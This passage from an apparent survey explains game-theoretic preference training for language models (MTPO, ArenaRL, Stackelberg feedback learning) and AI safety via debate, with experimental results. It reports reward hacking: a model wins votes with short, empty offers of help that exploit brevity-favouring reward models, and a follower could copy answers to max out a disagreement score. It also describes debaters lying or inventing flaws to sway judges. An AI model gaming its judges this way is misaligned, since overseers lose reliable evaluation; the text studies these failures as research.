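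If preferences arrive only at the end, the model needs another way to tell which of its earlier answers helped. Reinforcement learning usually does this with a value function, which gives the payoff a player can expect from a certain point onward. In Shani and colleagues' method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the value of giving answer *a* in conversation *s* is

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[P(*s*_(H+1) ≻ π′) | *s*, *a*],

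apart from a penalty for straying from the reference model. Here *s*_(H+1) is the player's finished conversation, and P(*s*_(H+1) ≻ π′) is its chance of beating a complete conversation by the rival policy π′. The player continues from its current state, while the rival starts again from the opening prompt.

The players cannot observe each other, so they share no position. Each player's conversation will be compared with one that may have differed from the first turn. A position partway through a conversation can therefore be judged against an opponent that starts from the beginning. This would not work in chess, where both players share a board.

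In the two-turn game, when a player is at 0, a rival that starts from the beginning may reach 0 or 1, which gives the 40% for gambling and 35% for keeping found above. If the rival started from the player's current state, it would always be at 0 too, and keeping would look 20 points better than gambling. The player would then learn to keep at 0, which is the wrong choice in the blind game.

Shani and colleagues prove that the overall gain from changing a policy is a sum of gains at individual states, measured with these values. MTPO can therefore improve the whole conversation by improving each turn separately. With the penalty, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium. After *t* rounds, its KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 32*HQ*²/(α²(*t* + 1)), where *Q* bounds the size of the values and α is the penalty's weight. A variant, MTPO-τ, plays a blend of the current policy and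 the reference model, much as Nash-MD does.

In theory, MPO also averages over all the conversations the rival might be in. The practical version instead samples several answers to the same conversation and compares them, and in the main chat experiment it ignores later turns. Each answer is still written without seeing the others, but the rivals now share a history. In the two-turn game, this version would learn to keep at 0.

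### Experiments

To test MTPO, Shani and colleagues built Education Dialogue, in which one model plays a teacher and another plays a student. Each student has a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher doesn't know at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example conversations and supplied the preferences used for training. The players were small T5 language models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

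The comparison included two kinds of training on single turns. In one, the judge saw two possible replies and estimated which would be better for the conversation as a whole. In the other, the conversation continued from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the two resulting conversations, which still shared the same history up to that reply.

With Flan-T5 XL as the judge, MTPO won about 60% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF trained in either of these ways. It won 91% against the starting model and 57% against a multi-turn version of RLHF that scored each finished conversation. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF 71% of the time using the smaller T5 model and 86% using the larger one.

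These results support judging whole conversations, at least when the conversation has a single goal. They are weaker evidence for letting the rival start from the beginning. Shani and colleagues point out that the version that played out both replies had another disadvantage, because its estimates came from the original policy and went out of date as the model changed. The student was also a model, and Gemini Ultra's preferences may not match those of real students.

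Aiming for a Nash equilibrium didn't help by itself. When trained on single-turn judgments about the effect of a reply, Nash-MD won only 37% of comparisons with RLHF. Shani and colleagues suspect that the judgments were inaccurate and that the errors affected Nash-MD more because it moved further from the reference model.

Their other test, Car Dealer, has a true score, the sale price. Standard reinforcement learning on the price reached 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 using only preferences between conversations. With models learned from preference data, MTPO reached 58.6 using a preference model, and RLHF reached 53.2 using a reward model. The preferences came from the prices through the Bradley–Terry formula, so they contained no cycles, and cycles cannot explain MTPO's advantage. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model.

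Wu, Viano and colleagues tested their methods on MT-bench-101, a set of multi-turn conversations covering 13 skills, such as remembering earlier details and correcting mistakes. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, used a small preference model called PairRM as the judge in training, and had GPT-4o mini grade the final conversations from 1 to 10. After three rounds the average scores were:

| Method | Score |
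|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.223 |
| DPO | 5.391 |
| Step-DPO | 6.442 |
| SPPO | 6.577 |
| MPO | 6.733 |
| OMPO | 6.776 |

DPO and Step-DPO learn from pairs of better and worse outputs, but Step-DPO works one step at a time. OMPO's score for rewriting an answer in a new format rose from 6.48 to 7.64, while its score for mathematical reasoning fell slightly.

In this experiment, SPPO was closer to the blind game than MPO or OMPO were, because it compared complete conversations that began at the opening prompt. The better results of MPO and OMPO therefore support comparing answers turn by turn from a shared history, rather than the theory of hidden conversations. In a separate test, MPO scored 6.630 after one round when the judge evaluated the current turn and 6.459 when it evaluated the end of the conversation.

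This is the opposite of what happened in Education Dialogue, probably because the tasks differ. A lesson builds toward one result, while the questions in an MT-bench-101 conversation can be only loosely connected.

On mathematics problems, it made almost no difference whether the judge looked at each step or only at the end. OMPO, whose judge only had to compare solutions, raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 85.6% to 87.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 55.4% to 57.9% on the harder MATH set. A version of Step-DPO that relied on GPT-4 to find the first mistake in each solution reached 86.8% on GSM8K and 58.4% on MATH.

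### Tool use and longer tasks

Conversations in which an agent uses tools can run much longer and are difficult to score one at a time. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that as an agent improves, a judge gives nearly all of its attempts similar scores, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The differences between attempts are then about as small as the random variation in the judge's scoring.

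Their method has the model attempt a task several times, each time with its own reasoning, tool calls and final answer. A judge compares whole attempts in pairs, and each attempt's rank in a tournament becomes its reward, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. Comparing every pair of eight attempts takes 28 matches. A knockout tournament, with preliminary matches to seed the attempts, takes 14 and trained an almost equally good model, with a win rate of 32.5% compared with 32.9% for the full set of matches. However, if the judge's preferences form a cycle, the winner of a knockout can depend on the draw.

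In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ArenaRL won 41.8% of travel-planning comparisons against reference solutions from strong commercial models. GRPO and GSPO, two common methods that score each attempt separately, reached 16.4% and 17.2%. On research tasks, ArenaRL produced a valid answer 99% of the time and GRPO 17%. But the tournament judge read the whole attempt, while the judge for the other two methods read only the final answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra information. *ArenaFlow* (2026) keeps the tournament but uses its result to credit or blame individual parts of each attempt.

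All these methods assume that the task ends. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that may never end. Each player's occupancy measure is now the long-run share of time the player spends in each state taking each action, and the payoff is again found by multiplying the two players' measures with a table of preferences.

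They prove that, under a standard condition on how states follow one another, a player loses nothing by looking only at the current state. The equilibrium is also easy to compute. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies, but an exact solution needs a linear program with only 41 variables. These results are more useful for a robot that keeps returning to the same few situations than for a chatbot, whose state is its whole transcript and never repeats because the transcript keeps growing.

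### Deploying a model that has no rival

After training, a deployed tutor has one student, one conversation and no rival. A blind policy can run as it did in training, because its input never included a rival's conversation. The sighted policy from the two-turn game cannot choose a move at quality 0, because its choice there depends on whether its rival is at 0 or at 1. A developer could give it an imaginary rival, but choosing one would mean guessing how good other conversations usually are, which blind training already takes into account.

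Blind play therefore suits deployment better, but the blind equilibrium may still not be what users want. A gamble from 0 averages 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1, which is worse than keeping. Overall, the blind equilibrium policy averages 0.45 and leaves 35% of users at −1. A model that always keeps averages 0.5 and leaves nobody at −1, yet it loses to the equilibrium policy 52.5% of the time.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result that the minimax winner is the best policy for a reward whenever a reward explains the preferences. Quality here is a single scale with no cycles, but Wang and colleagues assume that each action's outcome is certain, and a gamble's outcome is not. The judge reports only which conversation is better, so losing by 2 is no worse than losing by 1, and a player that is probably behind risks little by gambling.

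A judge that also considers the size of the difference can remove the incentive to gamble. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that if the strength of a preference equals the difference between two rewards, winning the contest and maximising the average reward lead to the same policy. In the two-turn game, suppose the chance of winning is ½ + (*q* − *q′*)/6, where *q* and *q′* are the two final qualities. Gambling from 0 then lowers the chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. Keeping is still slightly better under the Bradley–Terry formula with the same qualities as scores. Against a rival that always keeps, keeping wins 38.4% of the time and gambling wins 37.8%.

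## When the second player sees the first player's answer

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) changes one rule of the two-answer game. One player, the leader, writes an answer, and the other, the follower, reads it before writing its own. The prompt stays the same, and the preference judge still compares the two answers.

If π is the leader's policy and ω is the follower's, the game is

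max over π of min over ω of the average of P(*y* ≻ *y′* | *x*), with *y* drawn from π(· | *x*) and *y′* drawn from ω(· | *x*, *y*).

The only change is that the follower's policy, ω(· | *x*, *y*), also depends on the leader's answer *y*. Each player's objective also includes a penalty for deviating from a reference model, with weight τ_L for the leader and τ_F for the follower. If both weights are positive, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

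Despite the name, this isn't the usual Stackelberg game that Conitzer describes, in which the follower knows only the leader's probabilities. Here the follower sees the answer itself. It doesn't even need to know the leader's policy, because the best reply to an answer doesn't depend on how often the leader writes it. (Other alignment methods use the name for different games again. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes one in which the language model leads and the reward model follows, and in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) the leader picks the instructions on which other models compete.)

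### Solving the preference table again

In the earlier example with three groups of annotators, A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A follower that can see the leader's answer always writes the one that beats it:

| Leader writes | Follower replies | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 40% |
| B | A | 35% |
| C | B | 25% |

The leader should therefore always write A. Randomising can't help, because a mixture only averages the three figures in the last column. If the leader kept the blind equilibrium mixture of 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, it would win

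0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.3 × 25 = 34.5% of the time.

That mixture is safe in the blind game because the rival must play one answer against all three, whereas a follower that sees the answer can choose a different reply to each.

Seeing the leader's answer raises the follower's win rate by 10 percentage points, or by 15.5 if the leader plays as though the follower could not see it. Knowing only the leader's probabilities would not raise it. The 10-point gain comes entirely from the cycle. If one answer beat all the others, the leader would write it, the follower could do no better than copy it, and each would win half the time.

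Strictly, the leader can do without randomising only if there are no penalties. With them, the follower's best policy is

ω*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) ∝ ω_ref(*y′* | *x*, *y*) · exp(P(*y′* ≻ *y* | *x*)/τ_F),

where ω_ref is its reference model. If the reference model writes all three answers equally often and τ_F is 0.1, a follower that sees A replies with C 69% of the time, A 25% and B 6%.

### What a decisive leader gives up

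Pásztor and colleagues see an advantage in the leader being able to settle on one answer, since the randomness of the blind equilibrium may be undesirable where people need consistency. But when people disagree, a small shift in the size of the groups can change the leader's answer completely. Suppose the groups change from 40%, 35% and 25% to 37%, 38% and 25%. The leader switches from always writing A to always writing B, while the blind mixture only moves from 50/20/30 to 50/26/24. Munos and colleagues objected to reward models partly because of jumps like this.

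The leader also judges an answer only by the reply that beats it most heavily, which can lead it to choose an unpopular one. For example, 45% of each group might rank a fourth answer, D, first, while everybody else ranks it last. D would then lose to A, B and C by 55 to 45. A loses more heavily to C, by 60 to 40, so the leader would now write D, the only answer that a majority ranks last. The blind equilibrium never uses D, which would win only 45% of the time against it. A leader released without its follower could therefore be a poor model even if it had learned the game perfectly.

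### Asking for another answer

The follower can be useful after training because, unlike the sighted player in the two-turn game, it still has an answer to read. A user who doesn't like the first answer can ask for another, and the follower can improve on its last attempt as often as the user wants. Pásztor and colleagues call this inference-time refinement.

With the 40/35/25 groups, the leader writes A and the follower replies with C. If the follower is asked again, it replies to C with B. The table compares the share of users who have seen their favourite answer by then with the share under independent samples from the blind equilibrium.

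| Answers seen | Blind mixture | Leader, then follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 65% |
| 3 | 69% | 100% |

The follower does better because it never repeats an answer, but with only three answers, any model that avoided repeats would also reach 100% by the third. The order of its answers depends on the population's preferences, not the user's. A user in the first group, who ranks A over B over C, gets their favourite first and, if they ask for an improvement, their least favourite next.

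Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) had already proposed essentially the same game in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*. One model learns to improve any answer it sees, while another learns to write answers that leave little to improve. In their solution, the writer favours answers that the improver is unusually likely to repeat unchanged. They fit both roles to a fixed set of human comparisons, so the models don't have to play the game during training. They trained on one summarisation dataset and tested on another. After five rounds of revision, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 90% of the time, 15 percentage points more than DPO's did.

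### Training both roles in one model

SPO could train a single player because both players faced the same rewards. The leader and the follower don't, but Pásztor and colleagues still use only one network and give it two prompts. As leader, the model sees the user's request. As follower, it sees the request, the leader's answer and then a new message from the user, "Improve the previous answer!" Their algorithm, StackelbergGDA, repeats four steps:

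1. The model answers a request as leader.
2. It answers again as follower, with the first answer in its input.
3. The judge gives the probability that the leader's answer is better.
4. An update makes leader answers more likely if they did well, and follower answers more likely if they beat the leader's.

In the method's "two-timescale" update, the follower's part counts κ times as much as the leader's, with κ = 5 in the main experiments. This is meant to keep the follower close to its best reply while the leader changes slowly, so that the leader learns from the replies it will face. But the roles share their weights, so an update for one also changes the other. With a small model, raising κ from 1 to 5 improved the follower's win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to 80.6% and lowered the leader's from 76.1% to 72.3%. At κ = 10, both did worse than at 5.

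Taking turns should also make the game easier to learn than the blind one, where the players' strategies can keep cycling. The follower's best reply to each answer now stays the same, however often the leader gives that answer. For example, the best reply to A is always C. Once the follower has learned these replies, the leader's best answer stays the same too.

Pásztor and colleagues proved convergence only for the average policy and left open whether the latest policy converges. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) proved in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that, for a related algorithm, the latest policies converge to the equilibrium if both penalties are positive and the follower learns faster than the leader. After *t* steps, the leader's KL distance from the equilibrium is at most a constant times (1 − η_L τ_L)^*t*, where η_L is the leader's step size. The proof covers a finite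 list of answers with a separate probability for each, which a neural network doesn't have.

### Experiments

For their main comparison, Pásztor and colleagues built a judge whose preferences would form cycles. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained one reward model for each attribute, counting simpler and shorter answers as better, and treated the five models as a panel of annotators. P(*y* ≻ *y′*) is the share of the panel that scores *y* at least as high as *y′*. When they collected 20 answers to each test prompt, the panel's preferences formed a cycle on 57% of the prompts. The models were not very accurate, matching the human ratings between 59% and 78% of the time.

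Starting from Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained one model with StackelbergGDA, one with Nash-MD and one with RLOO, a standard RLHF method. The win rates were:

| Opponent | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| RLHF model | 61.3% | 65.6% |
| Nash-MD model | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| Its own leader | – | 60.5% |

The leader tied with the Nash-trained model, and the follower beat every model it was compared with. Larger models did less well. At 1.5 billion parameters, the leader won only 37.7% of comparisons with the Nash-MD model and the follower won 51.1%. At 3 billion, they won 36.2% and 49.3%, so at both sizes the method needed two answers to match the Nash-MD model's first. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that a smaller κ could close much of the leader's gap, and the 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training stopped. When Formenti and colleagues repeated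 the comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, with a shorter training run and a different judge, the leader beat the Nash-trained model 54.9% of the time. The ranking of the two methods seems to depend on the details of training.

A model could also have a high win rate and still be useless. With κ = 1, the 1.5-billion-parameter leader and follower both beat the starting model about 85% of the time, the best result of any setting, by answering every prompt with a short, empty offer to help if the user gave more details. These answers won votes reliably because two of the five annotators reward brevity and simplicity, and those two were also the most accurate at predicting the human ratings.

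The largest test started from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained only to imitate good answers, and used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. Besides AlpacaEval 2.0, Pásztor and colleagues used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
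| Starting model | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| Tulu 3 with DPO | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The follower scored almost 10 points higher than the leader on AlpacaEval and almost 10 lower on IFEval. Most of the IFEval loss seems to come from the prompt rather than the training, because the starting model's accuracy also fell, to 59.9%, when it answered in the follower's role. Pásztor and colleagues think the longer input may be responsible. The order of the instructions may also matter, because the latest one is to improve the answer and the length limit is two messages back. Without the correction for length, the DPO model beat the follower on AlpacaEval, 40.2% to 34.5%.

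### Seeing the rival or writing a second time

The follower's 60.5% win rate against its leader probably has a different cause from the 60% in the preference table. In the table, C beats A only because of the cycle, and C has no advantage over the blind equilibrium mixture. In the experiment, the follower also beat the Nash-MD model 59.4% of the time, even though it had read only its own leader's answer. Apart from the effect of a small penalty, a rival that can't see an equilibrium policy's answers should beat it no more than half the time. So the Nash-MD model must have been some way from equilibrium, and the follower's answers must have been better in general by this judge's standards, not just better replies to the leader.

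Pásztor and colleagues also had the follower improve the other models' answers. Comparing the two sets of results separates the benefit of seeing the rival's answer from the benefit of having any answer to work from.

| Opponent | Follower has read its own leader's answer | Follower has read the opponent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| RLHF model | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Nash-MD model | 59.4% | 60.0% |

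The follower gained less than one point from seeing the answer it had to beat. The comparison with the Nash-MD model is the cleanest, because that model's first answers were about as good as the leader's. With the starting model, the follower worked from a weaker draft, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of seeing it.

Generating a second answer doesn't reliably help by itself. When the other models got the same prompt to improve their own first answers, the starting model's second answer won 54.9% of the time, the Nash-MD model's 49.3% and the RLHF model's 40.3%. So most of the follower's advantage seems to come from training to write second answers. It's less clear that the follower needs to read the first answer, since it could win by ignoring that answer and writing a better one from scratch. Testing this would require training a second writer for just as long with the first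 answer hidden.

Studies of self-correction suggest that seeing a first attempt can make later ones worse. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small coding models up to eight more attempts at programs they had got wrong. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of tasks when each retry started from the original request, and 68.8% when it could see its failed program. Models that saw their last attempt wrote nearly the same program again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for those that didn't. The harm shrank as models got better, and at 7 billion parameters the two methods were about level. These models had not been specifically trained to revise, which could matter a lot. On competition mathematics, *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) found that refinement worked better after training.

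The follower also takes more compute than a single answer, because it uses two model calls. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that a model which criticises and rewrites its answer three times makes seven calls instead of one, and should have to beat seven independent attempts. If a developer could run a consistent judge after deployment, it could sample two answers blind and keep the better one, which would beat a single new answer from the same model two times in three. That's more than the follower's 60.5%, though the follower doesn't need a judge.

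Pásztor and colleagues also compared the models using equal numbers of answers. Each model produced up to five answers, and for each of the five attributes they compared its best answer with the best of the same number from the starting model. With one answer each, StackelbergGDA won 73.8% of the time and Nash-MD 72.6%. With two, StackelbergGDA won 77.3% and Nash-MD 71.8%, so refinement helped StackelbergGDA more than an extra sample helped Nash-MD. StackelbergGDA's lead over the starting model began to shrink after the third answer. Its later answers scored better on correctness, helpfulness and coherence but worse on brevity and simplicity.

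### Using the follower to find the judge's mistakes

Formenti and colleagues keep the order of play but change the players' objectives. Five preference models judge each pair of answers. The follower tries to write a reply on which the five disagree as much as possible, and the leader tries to write answers that make this hard. Disagreement is a rough sign that the judges are wrong. When a stronger language model's verdicts were taken as correct, the judges' average verdict was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons and on 40.6% of the tenth where they disagreed most.

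Training raised the share of comparisons with that level of disagreement from 10% in the untrained models to 33.7%. The share with both high disagreement and a wrong verdict rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. Overall, the judges made fewer mistakes on the trained models' answers than on the untrained models' (19.4% against 34.3%), and the game made those mistakes easier to find. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting them produces a better judge.

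They also found that a follower did better when its leader was learning too. It satisfied all the instructions in 35.1% of IFEval prompts after training against a changing leader, compared with 28.3% after training against a fixed one. A fixed leader has fixed weaknesses, which the follower can learn to exploit instead of writing a sensible answer. Seeing the leader's answer creates another loophole. If the payoff depended only on how close the judges' average was to 50–50, the follower could copy that answer word for word and get the highest possible score every time.

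None of these followers has much reason to point out a mistake. In the earlier example of an honest answer and one with an appealing falsehood, the answer the judge prefers wins regardless of who writes first. There is no cycle, so the follower gains nothing by reading the first answer. Reading it would help if the follower could make the judge more likely to notice the falsehood. But the reward models in Pásztor and colleagues' small experiments score each answer separately, so a correction in the second answer can't lower the score of the first. Formenti and colleagues instruct their follower not to mention the previous answer.

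## Debate: players who read each other's arguments

In the games so far, a player wins by writing something the judge likes better. In debate, a player can also win by showing the judge what is wrong with the other answer, which requires having read it. Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

1. Two players, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. The answers may be the same.
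3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. Each has read everything written so far.
4. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One player's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one player no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument instead of listing every point for and against. The players only have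 to argue during training. Afterwards, a developer can use the answer from step 2 without running the rest of the debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both players will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. Neither is forced to lie, since both can defend the same answer. Whether the claim is true depends on the judge and the question, so only experiments can settle it.

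The claim also assumes that the honest player can read the lie. In the earlier example, one answer is honest and the other contains an appealing falsehood. If the judge misses the falsehood 80% of the time, and picks the embellished answer in 80% of those cases, lying wins 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If the honest player can quote the falsehood and explain what's wrong with it, the judge might miss it only 30% of the time, and lying would win only 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the time. But a dishonest player can also read an honest answer and may invent a flaw in it, which the judge would have to recognize as false.

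### How a short debate can settle a huge question

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

If H answers a question *q* by itself, it can solve the problems in the class P. If Alice can first give H some evidence *x*, the answer is yes when

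∃*x*. H(*q*, *x*),

or "there is an *x* that H accepts". This gives the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. If Bob can reply with *y*, the answer is yes when

∃*x* ∀*y*. H(*q*, *x*, *y*),

or "there is a move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, H sides with Alice". Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

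The proof uses a standard theorem that any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as an alternating statement of this kind, with a polynomial-time H at the end. Irving and colleagues make H the judge. If the statement is true, Alice has a winning first move and a winning response to each of Bob's replies. If it's false, Bob has a winning reply to every move Alice makes. So with perfect play, Alice wins exactly when the statement is true.

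Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are from 0 to 15, and Alice claims there are 7 when there are really 6. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this on the half he picked until a single number is left.

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
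| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to 15 being prime. The judge checks, finds that it isn't, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but if a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts must be wrong too, so Bob can always choose a wrong part. If Alice had started with 6 and split it truthfully, Bob could not have won, whichever part he chose.

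The claim that Alice's total is right can be written as an alternating statement: there is a split such that, for every half Bob picks, there is a further split such that, for every half he picks next, and so on, the judge finds the last claim correct. The tree of possible debates has 16 end points, and each debate reaches one. For a billion numbers, about 30 rounds are enough. The judge does one addition per round and tests one number at the end.

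### What a blind Bob would lose

Suppose Bob had to name a number without reading Alice's counts, and Alice had to write them without knowing his choice. To reach the false total of 7, Alice must count at least one of the ten non-primes in the range as a prime. If she picks one at random, Bob finds it one time in ten. Alice then wins 90% of the time with the false total and every time with the true one. When Bob can read the counts, she always loses with the false total.

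With a billion numbers, a blind Bob would almost never find the error. Debate would be a random spot check, and training would give Alice almost no reason to be honest. The formula "for every *x* there is a *y* that refutes it" lets Bob choose a different *y* for each *x*, but a blind Bob needs one *y*, or one random mixture of *y*s, that works against every *x*.

Alice needs to read Bob's choices so that she only has to split the half he picked. Otherwise she would have to write a count for every range he might ask about, which means 31 counts for sixteen numbers and almost two billion for a billion numbers.

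### Who speaks when

Most debate experiments with language models don't use strict turns. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential study, had both debaters write their arguments for each round at the same time. Other studies kept this format, including *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), in which both sides wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's. In later rounds, each side read all the earlier speeches but not its opponent's current one. Prasad and Nguyen chose this design so that neither side would gain from the order of speaking.

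| | Strict turns | Both speak at once |
|---|---|---|
| Before his first speech, Bob has read | Alice's first speech | None of Alice's speeches |
| Before his last speech, Bob has read | All of Alice's speeches | Alice's speeches from earlier rounds |
| Speeches that nobody can answer | Bob's last | The last one from each player |

Speaking at the same time makes the game symmetric, but it lets each player end with a lie that the other has no chance to refute. The players also can't see each other's current move, so optimal play may require randomising, as in rock-paper-scissors. Irving and colleagues suggested this format in 2018 as one way to remove an unfair advantage from turn order, but warned that it might be noisier or harder to learn. They also suggested playing two debates, with the order reversed in the second, and judging them together, or giving one side extra points, as Go does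 for the player who moves second.

Their own experiment shows how much the order of play can matter. Two players saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In six-pixel debates where the liar had to name a digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, and going second raised its win rate by 3 percentage points (from 87.4% to 90.4%). When the liar didn't have to name a digit, going second raised the honest player's win rate by 14 points (from 67.4% to 81.5%).

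In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in ordinary language. Four models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each debater spoke three times. When they took strict turns, in five of the six pairings the second speaker won significantly more than half of the pairing's 290 debates. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest debater against the weakest. Each model spoke second in some of the debates, so o3 may have won from either position.

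It isn't clear how much of this advantage came from reading the other argument and how much from being the last thing the judge read. With simultaneous speeches, Carro and colleagues could show the judge both orders and average the results. They couldn't do that with strict turns, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers. A useful test would be to have a debater write a speech without seeing the other argument, then show that speech to the judge last.

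An advantage for the last speaker matters less if the debate has reached a point the judge can check, such as whether 15 is prime. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If each new statement is still reversing that opinion when the debate ends, the debate was too short or the judge was too weak.

Debaters also need to recognise when they have lost, and current models seem bad at this. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 policy debates between ten models and privately asked each debater after every speech how likely it was to win. Reading good objections didn't make the models less confident. Their average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, although the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. Even when a model debated a copy of itself and learned that its chance was exactly 50%, its average estimate rose to 57.1%. None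 of the models had been trained on this game, though.

### Does reading a critique help the judge?

In many early experiments, including the one by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a story that was hidden from the judge. Debate helped, partly because the debaters could quote the story. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak judges on a wider range of tasks and found smaller and less consistent gains when nothing was hidden from the judges.

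Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the model, the critic, read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it. The two then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

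| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, but remained significant.

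To see which part of the debate mattered, Elasky and colleagues showed the judge only the solution and the critic's first reaction, without the speeches. In the three pairings where debate had helped, the judge reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. So almost all the benefit came from one player reading the other's work once. On the programming problems, two independent consultants did not help the judge as much as debate did, which suggests that adding a second player is not enough if that player never examines the first solution.

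Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic had written. As judge, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the disagreement instead. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effect of these two conditions from that of the models' general ability.

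Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life, one for a true statement and the other for a false one. The debaters spoke at the same time, in three rounds of up to 100 words each, to avoid the bias toward second speakers found the year before. The study had 507 participants, some in debates and others in consultancy or group discussions.

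Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the debate judges happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. Majority votes among judges did somewhat better, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate raised its accuracy slightly when the belief was true, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and lowered it when the belief was false, from 13.1% to 8.1%, so a judge like this would reward whichever debater argued for the belief it already held.

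### Training models to debate

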